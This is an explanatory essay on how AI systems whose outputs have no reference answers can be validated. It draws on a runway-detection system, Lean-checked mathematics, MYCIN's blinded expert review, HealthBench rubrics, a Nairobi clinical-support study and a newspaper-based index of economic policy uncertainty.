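# What validation means for AI systems whose outputs have no reference answers

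## What validation means, and when a reference answer is missing

Validation means showing, with evidence, that a system is fit for a stated use. For most software and most measuring instruments, engineers get this evidence by running the system on cases whose correct output they already have and counting or measuring the errors. An answer that people accept as correct for this purpose is a reference answer (much of the literature calls it "ground truth"). Many AI systems that learn from data now produce outputs for which nobody has a reference answer. A model that names a disease or marks a comment as toxic outputs a concept or a judgement, and anyone who wants to validate it needs other evidence in place of the missing answer.

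A camera system for landing aircraft produces both kinds of output. It serves as a backup when GPS, or the radio beams that guide aircraft down to the runway, degrade or fail. In the system described in *Robust Validation to Geometric Perturbations for Autonomous Pose Estimation* (2026), a neural network takes the camera image and outputs candidate runways, each with a box around it, a confidence score between 0 and 1, and the image coordinates of a fixed number of points on the runway. A selection step keeps the candidate with the highest score if that score passes a threshold. A geometric solver then pairs the image points with the known positions of the same points on the ground and calculates the aircraft's position. *From Keypoints to Predictive Distributions* (2026) uses the four corners of the runway as the points.

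The corner coordinates are numerical outputs and, in principle, easy to validate. Someone has surveyed the runway, so if the test flight also has an independent record of where the camera was, geometry determines where each corner should appear in the image. The error can then be measured in pixels, or in metres after the solver has run. "Runway" is a semantic output, meaning a concept, category, judgement or text. People would usually agree on whether it is correct, but someone has to decide whether a closed runway with crosses painted on it counts, because a survey can't settle that.

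The numbers also depend on the concept. Suppose an airport has two parallel runways and the system gives the highest score to the wrong one. The corners it locates may be accurate to the pixel, but if they are paired with the surveyed coordinates of the intended runway, the aircraft's estimated position will be off to one side by roughly the distance between the runways. This is a mixed system, one that outputs both measurable quantities and concepts or derives one from the other, and a very low measured error in its numbers can hide a mistake in its concepts.

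### Verification, validation and the "validation set"

Engineers distinguish validation from verification. Verification means showing that a system meets its written specification, whether or not that specification suits the use. In *Verification and Validation in Artificial Intelligence*, a set of slides from Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, Kanal (2019) phrases verification as "Did I solve the problem correctly?" and validation as "Did I solve the correct problem?" People who simulate physical systems use almost the same wording. In *Verification and Validation for Trustworthy Scientific Machine Learning*, Jakeman, Barba and colleagues (2025) describe verification as solving the equations correctly and validation as solving the correct equations.

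The landing system illustrates the difference. Suppose its specification requires the network to locate every visible corner to within a few pixels. A team can test for that and may be able to prove something close to it. *LARD 2.0* (2026), which presents a dataset for landing systems, mentions earlier work that used formal verification to obtain robustness guarantees for networks of this kind. On final approach, however, corners can leave the frame or become hidden behind something else. *Keyline Detection with YOLO* (2026) points out that a solver that relies only on corners then loses its redundancy or fails entirely. If it fails, the system can't give the aircraft a position, even though the network still meets its specification for visible corners. *LARD 2.0* also criticizes work on vision-based landing for rarely describing the intended operating conditions in detail. This is a particular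 problem for validation, because a team can't show that a system is fit for a use that hasn't been specified.

Machine learning uses the word "validation" in its own, confusing way. Developers usually split their data into a training set, from which the model learns, a "validation set", on which they compare versions of the model and pick settings such as the size of the network, and a test set, which they hold back until the end. The validation set is thus used to develop the model. ASME's *Introduction to VVUQ* (2025), teaching material from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers on verification, validation and uncertainty quantification, reserves the word for comparison with measurements that played no part in development. By that rule, a developer who picks the best of fifty versions by their score on some data cannot also use those data to validate it. The test set satisfies the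 rule, but a good score on it shows only that the model reproduces the labels somebody attached to similar data. It does not show whether the labels measure the right thing or whether the data resemble what the model will meet in use.

### Four definitions

People who agree on all of this still define validation in at least four ways, which differ considerably in how much they rely on a reference answer.

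ASME defines validation as agreement with the real world. The modeller builds a model for a particular context of use, checks its numerical errors, and collects measurements, preferably from experiments run for the purpose. The modeller then estimates the uncertainty in both the measurements and the model's outputs, and compares the measurements with the outputs. The measurements should reflect the intended use, so a model of city traffic needs to be validated on rush-hour data. The validation domain is the set of input conditions for which measurements exist. If the conditions of use extend beyond that domain, the modeller is extrapolating.

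This definition relies most heavily on reference answers, because every validation point needs a measured value to compare with the output. That value is often missing where people want to use the model. Jakeman and colleagues give the example of a Greenland glacier. The modeller tunes the model on the speed of the ice surface, validates it on how fast the grounding line (where the ice leaves its bed and starts to float) moved over the past decade, and then predicts the glacier's change in mass in 2100. Nobody can measure that change yet, so confidence in the prediction rests on an argument that what held in one domain will hold in another. The difficulty is worse for semantic outputs, because it is unclear what instrument would measure them.

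A broader definition of validation does not require comparing outputs with reference answers. Kanal defines validation as confirming, with "objective evidence", that a system meets the requirements of its particular intended use. This definition comes from ISO 9000, the quality-management vocabulary of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). IEEE 1012, an engineering standard for verification and validation, likewise ties validation to intended use and users' needs. A requirement may concern a later result, such as pilots landing safely with the camera system when GPS fails. The evidence can then come from flights, without anyone scoring each output against a correct one. This flexibility makes the definition easy to use in different fields, but it also leaves whoever writes the requirements to decide what counts as success. A requirement such as "the system shall mark toxic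 comments as toxic" still calls for a reference answer about which comments are toxic.

Psychological testing has lived with missing answers for longer than any branch of engineering, since no key exists for a person's intelligence or trust in others. Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, summarise how the field dealt with this. Early testers called a test valid for whatever it predicted. Later theorists brought in construct validity for attributes with no single criterion, a construct being the attribute that a score is meant to capture. In 1989 Samuel Messick argued that validity belongs to the interpretation and use of scores, and that a test by itself is neither valid nor invalid. Michael Kane, in 2013, set validation out as a chain of inferences:

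- from a performance to a score;
- from the score to performance on similar tasks;
- from similar tasks to performance in the real domain;
- from there to a decision.

Each inference rests on assumptions, and each assumption needs its own evidence.

Peh and colleagues give an example of how such a chain can break even when the marking is perfect. They design tests of how well people work with an AI assistant, which candidates can use during the test. A candidate who pastes the task into the assistant and submits whatever it produces may score as well as a skilled user. Even if the examiner applies a complete answer key without error, that score still measures the AI. Reference answers for every item are therefore not enough for validation in Messick's and Kane's sense. Validation in this sense also doesn't require a reference answer for the construct itself, which makes it attractive for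 AI outputs like "toxic". It requires evidence for the inferences, and some of that evidence is straightforward to collect. Peh and colleagues ran grading tests with candidates who only copied, and one in 155 reached the passing standard.

The newest of the four definitions comes from economics, where researchers now use language models to turn millions of documents into data. In *The Measurement Revolution?*, Dell and Rambachan (2026) define validation as "anchoring measurement to explicit, observable criteria", rather than arguing informally that a measure is reasonable. The researcher writes down what counts as an instance of the concept and how to handle edge cases, has the rule carefully applied to a sample of the material, and scores the model against the resulting labels. Dell and Rambachan still call these labels "ground truth", but stress that they mean the result of carefully implementing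 a well-specified construct, not fundamental truth.

The reference answer exists here because someone wrote a rule that a runway with painted crosses does not count. Anyone who reads the rule can check whether the label "runway" has been applied correctly. Dell and Rambachan treat whether the rule was sensible for landing aircraft as a separate question of construct validity (the evidence for that appears with their main example, economic policy uncertainty). They accept that a criterion may be a flawed version of the concept, but they value it because other people can see, dispute and refine it.

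The four definitions differ mostly in when a team can stop validating, and they do not directly contradict one another. Under Dell and Rambachan's definition, a team has validated its measure once it has established, on a proper sample, how far the model departs from the rule and has corrected for that departure. Kane would also want an explanation of why a score under that rule supports the decision someone is about to make.

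ISO has been writing guidance on testing AI systems, the ISO/IEC 42119 series, but the part on validation has been slow to arrive. ISO (2025) published Part 2, an overview of testing AI systems, in November 2025. Part 3 covers verification and validation analysis, meaning formal methods, simulation and evaluation used alongside testing. ISO (2025) put a final draft of Part 3 to the vote between July and September 2025 and referred it back to the committee in October. ISO (2026) registered a second draft for formal approval on 6 February 2026 and was still selling it as a draft in August. Part 7, on red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave), and Part 8, on the quality of generative text systems, were at a much earlier stage when ISO listed them in June 2026. The introduction to the 2025 draft of Part 3 says that "some" AI systems can be validated against the needs of users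 and organisations, and the draft does not specify one approach for all of them.

### The oracle problem

That draft also notes that testers may not know the expected result of a test beforehand. The drafters have self-driving cars in mind, which developers tested among human drivers and whose right behaviour may change as more of the traffic drives itself. Software testers have had a name for the general difficulty for more than forty years. They use the word "oracle" for whatever decides whether an output is correct, such as a table of values, a person or another program. Weyuker (1982) argued in *On Testing Non-Testable Programs* that testers routinely assume they have an oracle and often do not. She called a program non-testable if no oracle exists, or if deciding whether an output is correct would take extraordinary effort. Her standard case is a program that somebody wrote to find an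 answer that was not already available.

Weyuker argued that such programs can still be tested. A tester can often tell that an output is wrong without knowing the right one. For example, a program that returns 1.4 for the sine of an angle must be wrong, because no angle has a sine above 1. A tester can also have a second team write an independent program for the same task and investigate every case where the two disagree, though this method misses mistakes that both teams made.

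For AI systems, the remedy for a missing reference answer depends on why it is missing. Often the answer is just too expensive to get. A trained reader could label any one of ten million newspaper articles, but no research budget covers all of them, so it makes sense to label a random sample carefully and use it to learn what errors the model makes. In other cases the answer will exist only later, as it will for a forecaster or the glacier modeller waiting for 2100. Spending more will not produce the answer sooner, and the decision usually cannot wait, so people look for defects they can see today, such as forecasts that contradict one another.

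A different problem arises when a correct answer exists but no available judge can recognise it. A patient without access to a radiologist cannot tell which of two fluent, conflicting accounts of a scan is right, though a radiologist might settle the question in a minute. As AI systems come to do work beyond experts' abilities too, no better judge will be available, and the remaining hope is to find procedures that let a weaker judge reach the right answer.

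Sometimes several answers are right. Two good summaries of the same report may share hardly a sentence, and two careful people may disagree over whether a joke is toxic without either being mistaken. Dell and Rambachan treat annotators' remaining disagreement as a sign of where the definition, procedure or criterion needs refining, and often it probably is. But a sharper rule can also force agreement by ruling out one of two reasonable readings. If both readings are reasonable, hiring more raters gives a more precise estimate of how people split, but not the single label that the scoring formula requires.

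### A check without an answer key

Some outputs can be checked without a reference answer, and mathematics has the clearest example. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers by an AI model, many of them on open problems with no reference answers. Around 45% came with some code in Lean, a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs in a form that a computer can check step by step. Lean accepts a proof if every step follows, so the check doesn't require a known proof for comparison. OpenAI has since withdrawn three of the papers, none of which came with Lean code, because of a sign error.

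The computer cannot check whether the formal statement is the one people had in mind. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who are learning Lean, illustrates this with a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n at least 3, aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. The statement looks right but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts the statement as well-formed but will never accept a proof of it. This mistake is fairly harmless, since anyone who tries to prove the statement gets stuck.

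A true statement about what was checked can mislead readers who take it to cover more than it does. According to Xena, of the 290 OpenAI theorems that come with Lean code, around 38 have code that does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that it did. One of these papers claims to prove, in full generality, Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in commutative algebra open since 1960. The headline theorem in its Lean code is a different one, Corollary 5.4 of the paper, which Xena calls an impressive achievement in its own right. A reader told only that "the proof is checked in Lean" would wrongly believe that the computer had checked the proof of the conjecture. Xena reports no reason to expect the remaining Lean statements to differ from the theorems in the papers, but says that in many cases nobody has compared them yet.

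Checking the proof is verification, with the formal statement as the specification, and comparing that statement with the theorem people meant is validation. Validation takes a human reader who understands both, and that reader has no reference answer either. But the reader has much less to judge, because a computer checks the proof. Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem ran to 13 million lines of code. Xena reports that an attempt to compile it ran out of memory and that the work had to move to a borrowed machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, but checking the proof did not require anyone to read all that code.

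The saving is sometimes smaller. Axiom, an AI company, has a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions written by AI, and Xena's author has not met anyone who claims to have checked them carefully. Xena considers the fact that Axiom's system proved the statement to be by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right. Presumably this is the Fermat example in reverse, because a wrong definition of one of those groups would most likely make the theorem false, and then no proof would compile.

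All of this depends on mathematicians having agreed, down to the last symbol, on what counts as a proof. No such agreement exists for good medical advice or toxicity, and people would dispute any formal definition of either. A substitute for reference answers is most needed in cases like these, which are the least like mathematics.

### How much confidence is enough

A system's assurance level is the confidence people require before they allow it into use, and they set it by the consequences of failure. A network that finds runways in images may be acceptable for sorting holiday photographs even if it is wrong one time in twenty. The same network needs much stronger evidence before it guides an aircraft to the ground. Assurance level therefore depends on how a system is used, and medical regulators and aviation authorities have built schemes of graded levels on this idea.

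The number of failure-free trials needed grows quickly as the acceptable failure rate falls. If a system fails with probability p on each independent trial, the chance that it gets through n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below p, a tester needs that chance to be under 5%, which takes roughly 3/p trials without a failure. That is 299 trials for a failure rate of one in a hundred and about three million for one in a million. Kanal lists confidence intervals and similar statistics among the techniques that become impractical when failures are rare and very costly. The formula also assumes that someone can tell after each trial whether the system failed. A simulator can do this automatically for runway corners, but three million diagnoses or pieces of advice would need judgments from people who may not agree.

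## MYCIN and HealthBench: doctors as judges of medical advice

MYCIN was a program that recommended antibiotics for serious infections. Researchers at Stanford began building it in the early 1970s, using rules drawn from specialists, published cases and hospital records. It first covered bacteria in the blood and later meningitis, an infection of the membranes around the brain and spinal cord. Doctors often have to treat meningitis before the laboratory has identified the organism. A good prescription therefore covers the likely causes without adding too many drugs that may harm the patient, and there were no reference answers for judging that balance.

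MYCIN's developers compared its advice with what experts would say given the same information. *The Problem of Evaluation*, their chapter on what they learned from testing the program, explains why they rejected both the laboratory's eventual finding and the patient's recovery as reference answers. A prescription that covers the four most likely bacteria is sensible even if the laboratory later grows a fifth that no expert had expected. Patients also die after the best available treatment, and some get better on the wrong drug. By the developers' standard, MYCIN was right whenever it matched the experts' view, even if later events proved both MYCIN and the experts wrong.

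### Hiding the program among the doctors

For the first formal evaluation, in 1974, Edward Shortliffe asked five infectious-disease specialists at Stanford to review MYCIN's advice on 15 patients. They approved just under 75% of it. Critics pointed out that prescribing habits and drug resistance differ between regions, so for a second evaluation the team recruited ten reviewers, half of them from outside Stanford, and paid them a small fee. Some took more than a year to return the forms. The developers had improved the program considerably in the meantime, but approval was again about 75%. The developers had wanted 90% approval before anyone used MYCIN on patients.

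The team could not tell what the 75% meant. The reviewers knew they were judging a computer, and some of their comments had more to do with computers than with antibiotics. One wrote that the program lacked "an adequate sense of how sick this patient is". Nobody had measured how often the same reviewers would approve of a colleague's prescriptions. If specialists approved of only 75% of each other's prescriptions, MYCIN might already have been as good as they were.

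Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979), in *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, dealt with both problems by hiding the program's prescriptions among those of human prescribers. A physician who did not know MYCIN's methods picked ten difficult meningitis cases from the records of a county hospital, including at least one tuberculous, one fungal, one viral and one bacterial case. The team summarized each patient's condition as it was before treatment. Five Stanford faculty members, a research fellow, a resident and a medical student each prescribed from the summaries. They could use any textbooks and had no time limit. MYCIN worked from the same summaries. The treatment the hospital had actually given was the tenth prescription for each case.

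The team put all the prescriptions into one format, shuffled them and sent them to eight specialists elsewhere who had published on meningitis. Each specialist first wrote down what they would prescribe, then rated each of the ten prescriptions as equivalent to that choice, an acceptable alternative, or not acceptable. None of the specialists knew that one of the prescribers was a program. In the results below, "acceptable" covers the first two ratings.

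| Prescriber | Acceptable ratings, out of 80 | Cases in which at least five of the eight raters approved | Cases in which the drugs missed a treatable organism |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Faculty member 1 | 50 (62.5%) | 5 | 1 |
| Faculty member 2 | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Research fellow | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Faculty member 3 | 46 (57.5%) | 4 | 0 |
| Treatment actually given | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
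| Faculty member 4 | 44 (55%) | 5 | 0 |
| Resident | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
| Faculty member 5 | 34 (42.5%) | 3 | 0 |
| Student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

MYCIN beat the best faculty member by only two ratings out of 80, too small a margin to conclude that MYCIN was better. Its rating was still well above the faculty average of 55.5%. The spread across all ten prescribers is hard to explain by chance, and the low scores of the resident and the student are reassuring, because raters who could not tell a student from a professor would be useless as judges.

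The last column comes closest to a comparison with reference answers, since the laboratory did eventually identify the organisms. On its own it would be a poor standard, because a program that prescribed every drug would get a perfect score. The hospital's doctors never missed a treatable organism, but they did this by prescribing several broad-spectrum drugs. In eight of the ten cases they gave two or three drugs, and in six of those eight a single drug or none would have been enough.

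### Experts who reject each other's plans

The faculty members were specialists at a leading hospital, and three of them would have qualified for the panel of raters. Yet that panel rejected more than four in ten of the faculty's prescriptions. The developers concluded that their 90% target had probably been unrealistic. (The 65% and the earlier 75% are not directly comparable, because the disease was different and the later cases were difficult on purpose. MYCIN and the faculty prescribed for the same patients, so their scores can be compared.)

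Reed Letsinger, a graduate student in the group, reexamined the ratings in 1979. He found that two raters picked at random agreed on whether a prescription was acceptable only 59% of the time. For 53 of the 100 prescriptions, neither approval nor rejection had a two-thirds majority. He looked for a pattern that would let the team correct the scores, such as a few odd cases, a mix of strict and lenient raters, or rival schools of thought, but none explained much of the disagreement. The raters also contradicted themselves in 37 of the 800 ratings, apparently in part because some reacted to the doses when asked to judge only the choice of drugs.

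The rest was mostly disagreement among competent people about hard cases. For one patient with meningococcal meningitis, MYCIN prescribed penicillin alone, and so did four of the raters. The other four would have added a second drug until the laboratory had confirmed the organism, and they rated MYCIN's choice as not acceptable. A score of 65% therefore means that a specialist from this panel, given one of these cases, would have accepted MYCIN's choice about two times in three, not that MYCIN was wrong a third of the time.

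Even 59% flatters the raters, because two people who approve half of all prescriptions by tossing coins will agree half the time. Cohen's kappa, a statistic that the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this. If pₒ is the share of items on which two raters agree and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, then

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ).

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Suppose two doctors each approve 80% of treatment plans and agree on 80% of them. By chance, both would approve 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of plans and both would reject 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, so pₑ is 68%. Kappa is then (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.12 / 0.32 = 0.375, which means the doctors' 80% agreement is little more than a third of the way from chance to perfect agreement.

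A rough version of the same calculation gives a kappa of about 0.18 for MYCIN's raters. They gave 428 favourable ratings out of 800, or 53.5%, and two people approving at random at that rate would agree about 50% of the time. The raters actually agreed 59% of the time. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) reports much higher kappas, between 0.865 and 0.895, for two reviewers who sorted recommendations about AI evaluation into categories. But it is much easier to agree on how to sort text by a coding scheme than on how to treat a patient who may have tuberculosis.

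Kappa depends on how often the raters approve, as well as how often they agree. If the two doctors in the example had each approved half of the plans and still agreed on 80%, their kappa would have been 0.6. Kappa also measures only agreement, so two doctors who had learned the same outdated rule could score a perfect 1.

The ratings still have value despite the low kappa. Averaging over eight raters and ten cases cancels much of the individual disagreement, and the panel could still separate the student from the professors. But a single specialist's verdict on a single prescription carries little information. If one specialist had supplied the reference answers, MYCIN's score would have largely measured how closely it agreed with that specialist.

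### An acceptable range, stated in advance

MYCIN was an expert system, a program meant to reproduce specialists' reasoning in a narrow field. Few developers of such systems tested them as carefully as MYCIN's did. *Validation of Expert System Performance* (1986), a technical report from Virginia Polytechnic Institute, criticized past validation as mostly ad hoc and informal, and in some cases "of dubious value". O'Keefe, Balci and Smith addressed the problem in a 1987 article, and O'Keefe and O'Leary turned the advice of that period into a tutorial, *Expert system verification and validation* (1993).

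They argue that a model of human expertise will never be perfect, so its developers should say at the outset how good it has to be, or its "acceptable performance range." This may be the level of an expert, but a good trainee's level can be enough for some uses, and for others the system has to outperform the people it replaces. MYCIN's developers had chosen a target of 90% before they knew how well their own colleagues could do. Measuring human performance first would have given them a more meaningful target.

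A tester who applies such a standard may reject a system that is good enough, which O'Keefe and O'Leary call the builder's risk, or accept one that is not, which they call the user's risk. The acceptable balance between these risks depends on how the system will be used. A high user's risk was acceptable for R1/XCON, a program that configured computers for their manufacturer, because the people who previously did the job were so inconsistent. For medical systems, O'Keefe and O'Leary say that the user's risk must be shown to be virtually zero, and they admit that showing this is very difficult.

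They also warn that a claim that a system is "90% correct" may mean nothing, because the figure depends on the cases the tester chose. Between 95% and 98% of American firms do not go bankrupt in a given year, so a program could classify 95% of firms correctly without spotting a single bankruptcy. Yu and colleagues picked difficult cases of several types for a similar reason. As a result, their 65% is a poor guide to how likely specialists would be to approve of MYCIN's advice for the next patient.

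For outputs that are hard to mark, O'Keefe and O'Leary recommend what they call a Turing test, after Alan Turing's proposal that a judge try to tell a machine from a person by their answers. In their version, an independent expert rates outputs from the system and from human experts without knowing which are which. This avoids assuming that the human answers are right. Their main example is MYCIN's meningitis study. The method takes a lot of expert time, and putting every answer into a common form is laborious, so they expected developers to use it once, shortly before release. A developer who changes the system every few weeks would need a new panel each time.

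### Rubrics, or judging before the answer arrives

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, avoids that problem by having doctors write down their judgements in advance. It has 5,000 realistic health conversations, each ending with a message the model must answer. According to TechRound, OpenAI worked on it with 262 doctors from 60 countries. The doctors wrote a rubric for each conversation, listing what a reply should or should not contain. *ClinConsensus* (2026), which presents a Chinese medical benchmark, counts 48,562 criteria in HealthBench, with a median of 11 per conversation.

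Each criterion carries up to ten points, or a penalty if it describes something harmful. A language model, GPT-4.1, checks which criteria the reply meets. The score is the points earned minus any penalties, divided by the highest possible total. In an invented example, a parent asks about a two-month-old baby with a fever. The rubric might give 10 points for telling the parent to get the baby seen urgently, 6 for asking whether the baby is feeding and 4 for avoiding jargon, and take off 8 for suggesting aspirin. A jargon-free reply that sends the family to hospital urgently without asking about feeding, but also suggests aspirin, would earn 10 + 4 − 8 = 6 points out of 20, a score of 0.3.

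One of MYCIN's raters would presumably have marked that reply "not acceptable". With a rubric, a reply's good points can make up for a dangerous one, and an average across thousands of conversations can hide the dangerous replies altogether. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), a survey, reports that leading models had doubled their average HealthBench scores within a year, but their worst-case performance was still a third lower. A specialist who reads a prescription can also notice an unexpected mistake, while a grader with a fixed rubric has no criterion for mistakes its writers did not foresee.

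OpenAI checked the automatic grader against doctors. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports that GPT-4.1 agreed with doctors about as often as doctors agreed with each other. How demanding that standard is depends on the doctors. A grader that matched MYCIN's raters as well as they matched one another would have agreed with any one of them only six times in ten. (Validating an AI judge raises further problems of its own, which come up with toxic comments.)

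The doctors' disagreement may also affect what the scores measure. A chart of 2025 results from OpenAI includes a separate score for criteria that at least two physicians had validated. Every model in the chart scored between 88.7% and 96.5% on those criteria, while the same models ranged from 32.0% for GPT-4o to 67.2% for GPT-5 in its thinking mode on the full benchmark. The criteria with the best evidence of agreement among doctors thus did little to separate the models. They may have been easy because they covered basic points that no doctor would dispute. A model that gained thirty points overall did so mostly on criteria for which OpenAI had shown less agreement.

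By late 2026 the original benchmark was no longer much use for comparing the best models. *InclusionMed* (2026), a project that audits medical benchmarks, ran eight models on it and dropped it because the scores were too close together. The project also dropped three tests of medical knowledge, one of them made of exam questions, because the models scored near the top. O'Keefe and O'Leary had warned against exams in 1993 because they test for minimum competence across a wide field rather than for expertise.

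OpenAI's successor to HealthBench, HealthBench Professional, came out in April 2026 and has 525 cases based on what clinicians ask a chatbot at work. According to its abstract, three or more physicians wrote and revised each rubric over three phases, so each rubric now reflects more than one doctor's judgment. Some of the physicians' agreement may come from excluding a reasonable view, as can happen whenever a rule is made more precise.

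OpenAI also had physicians answer the cases, with unlimited time and web access. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports that the physicians scored 43.7, GPT-5.4 scored 48.1, and the same model inside OpenAI's product for clinicians scored 59.0. As with MYCIN, the human score is the most useful, because it shows how far a competent doctor falls short of other doctors' expectations. But it is harder to interpret than MYCIN's, because a doctor writing to a colleague may leave out things that earn points on the rubric, and a model that writes at length may meet more criteria, which is why the benchmark adjusts its scores for length. OpenAI also chose the cases partly because they were difficult for its own models, which should have lowered the models' scores relative to the doctors'.

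InclusionMed ran the newer models in the autumn of 2026 and broke the results down by skill:

| Model | Clinical decisions | Patient communication | Safety and ethics | Medical calculation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 63.6 | 82.0 | 62.5 | 56.3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 59.5 | 69.8 | 58.9 | 48.4 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 52.8 | 64.4 | 51.0 | 54.0 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 51.2 | 61.4 | 21.0 | 42.6 |
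| Median of the ten best models overall | 55.5 | 69.1 | 48.8 | 47.0 |

All ten models did better at talking to patients than at making clinical decisions, and worse at planning treatment than at assessment and diagnosis. DeepSeek's model is close to Gemini on decisions but thirty points behind it on safety and ethics. A single average would obscure that gap. Even on its weakest skill, GPT-6 Astra scored above the physicians' overall 43.7, but the two figures come from different organisations' runs, and such comparisons are unreliable. Reuel and colleagues found that only one party had reported a score for 98% of the model-benchmark pairs in their collection. Where several organisations had reported on the same measure, their results differed by more than the 5% threshold about half the time.

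A high score still doesn't reliably show how well a system would work in a particular clinic. InclusionMed could identify the country for 338 of the 1,034 tasks in its five benchmarks, and 318 of those were set in the United States. The critics who wanted raters from outside Stanford in the 1970s had a similar concern.

### Doctors' ratings and patients' recovery

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in Nairobi, where most of the clinicians are clinical officers with three years of training and a year's internship. Penda's clinical quality and IT teams worked with the vendor of its medical-records software to build AI Consult, a tool that runs in the background and reads the patient's record as the clinician fills it in. It shows green if it finds nothing wrong, yellow for advice the clinician may ignore, and red for a serious concern the clinician must acknowledge before going on. Korom,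 Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, compared visits to clinicians with and without the tool, 39,849 in total. The research team, which included staff from Penda and OpenAI, collected doctors' ratings and also surveyed the patients.

Independent physicians who reviewed the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had the tool. Every clinician who had the tool and answered a survey said it improved the care they gave. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients whose clinicians had the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the other patients. The difference was not statistically significant.

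The doctors' ratings may have captured harms that follow-up calls to patients could not detect. Korom and colleagues calculate that the tool prevented one treatment error for every 13.9 visits, a drop of about 7 percentage points. If that was a 13% relative reduction, the physicians must have found treatment errors in about 55% of visits without the tool. Yet nearly all of those patients said they felt better when someone rang them, so most of what the raters counted as errors were of a kind that people in primary care recover from anyway. For example, Korom and colleagues describe a case where the tool led a clinician to remove an unnecessary antibiotic. A patient with a cold gets well with or without the antibiotic, but doctors can still count it as an error because it may harm other people years later through resistant bacteria.

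The ratings have their own weakness, however, because the physicians judged the visits from the written record, and the tool works by reading that record and pointing out what is missing. The largest improvement, 32%, was in errors of history-taking, where a question the clinician asked but did not write down looks the same as one never asked. Some of the improvement may therefore reflect better notes rather than better history-taking. Korom and colleagues also had language models rate the visits. GPT-4.1, the model that grades HealthBench, found a 22% reduction in treatment errors, about two-thirds larger than the 13% the physicians found.

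The result from the patients also does not show that the tool failed to help them. The fall from 4.3% to 3.8% is a reduction of about 12%, close to the reduction in treatment errors, so it is as consistent with a real benefit as with none. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of that size, a study would need answers from about 24,000 patients in each group, and more if patients of the same clinician tend to have similar outcomes. This study had fewer than 40,000 visits in total.

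This standard defence of expert ratings is a good one. Bad outcomes are rare in most of medicine, some take years to appear, and they have many causes besides the advice. O'Keefe and O'Leary describe a further difficulty, using an example from the 1987 article. A bank's expert predicts that a company will do badly, the bank withdraws its support, and a year later the company is doing badly, partly because of the prediction. A doctor's diagnosis likewise changes the treatment, and so changes the outcome that might have confirmed it. Assigning clinicians to the tool at random can deal with much of the confounding, but bad outcomes would still be rare, and the model will be obsolete by the time a study has followed patients for five years.

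The defence supports using ratings as early evidence, but not as evidence that a system benefits patients. Yu and colleagues were careful about this distinction, writing that MYCIN compared favourably with specialists and leaving its effect on patient care to later studies in clinics.

Harm is even harder to rule out. Penda's patient safety reports contained no case in which the tool's advice actively caused harm. If clinicians had the tool in about half of the visits, that is about 20,000 visits without a known case. Provided the reports caught every case, we can say with 95% confidence that such harm occurs in fewer than about one in 6,700 visits. But Penda sees more than 1,000 patients a day, so with the tool in every visit, a rate just under that limit would mean about one harmed patient a week.

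## Economic policy uncertainty: measuring a concept in newspaper articles

Many economists suspect that firms put off investing and hiring when they can't tell what the government will do next. Testing this requires a measure of that uncertainty, which no instrument records. In *Measuring Economic Policy Uncertainty*, Baker, Bloom and Davis (2016) built one by counting newspaper articles. An article counts if it contains "economic" or "economy", "uncertain" or "uncertainty", and at least one of a few policy terms such as "Congress", "deficit" or "Federal Reserve". For each of ten large American newspapers, they divided the monthly count by the number of articles the newspaper published that month. They put the ten series on a common scale, averaged them, and set the index's mean for 1985 to 2009 at 100.

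The index rises sharply around the Gulf Wars, the attacks of 11 September 2001, the collapse of Lehman Brothers and the debt-ceiling dispute of 2011. Bloomberg and Reuters carry it for banks, investors and policymakers. FRED, the US central bank's public database, includes a version that adds two other components to the newspaper count. This version, *Economic Policy Uncertainty Index for United States*, had monthly values up to December 2025.

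This case is easier than MYCIN's in one respect, because any trained student can decide whether an article discusses economic policy uncertainty, whereas specialists in meningitis are scarce. But people have to agree on what the student should look for, and nobody can pay students to read millions of articles. Language models seem to remove that cost, since a researcher can paste a definition into a prompt and get a label for every article within hours. However, the labels come with no evidence that the definition is good or that the model followed it.

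### Three definitions, three series

Dell and Rambachan imagine three researchers who measure economic policy uncertainty in different but defensible ways. One counts keywords, another asks a language model whether each article conveys uncertainty about economic policy, and a third counts only federal policy. The table shows how they would treat four articles if the model follows its instructions. The first two articles are based on examples in *Uncertainty over Uncertainty* (Keith, O'Connor and colleagues, 2020), which come from the original project's hand-labelled articles and coding guide.

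| Article | Keywords | Model, any economic policy | Model, federal policy only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing shops cannot predict demand because several states may raise their sales taxes | No | Yes | No |
| It is unclear whether Washington will pay small firms to hire | No | Yes | Yes |
| The economic outlook is uncertain; elsewhere in the article, Congress votes on an unrelated matter | Yes | No | No |
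| Banks call the economy uncertain because Congress may rewrite financial regulation | Yes | Yes | Yes |

In a month when many states argue over sales taxes, the series for all economic policy rises and the federal series stays flat. The keyword series changes only if reporters happen to use its keywords.

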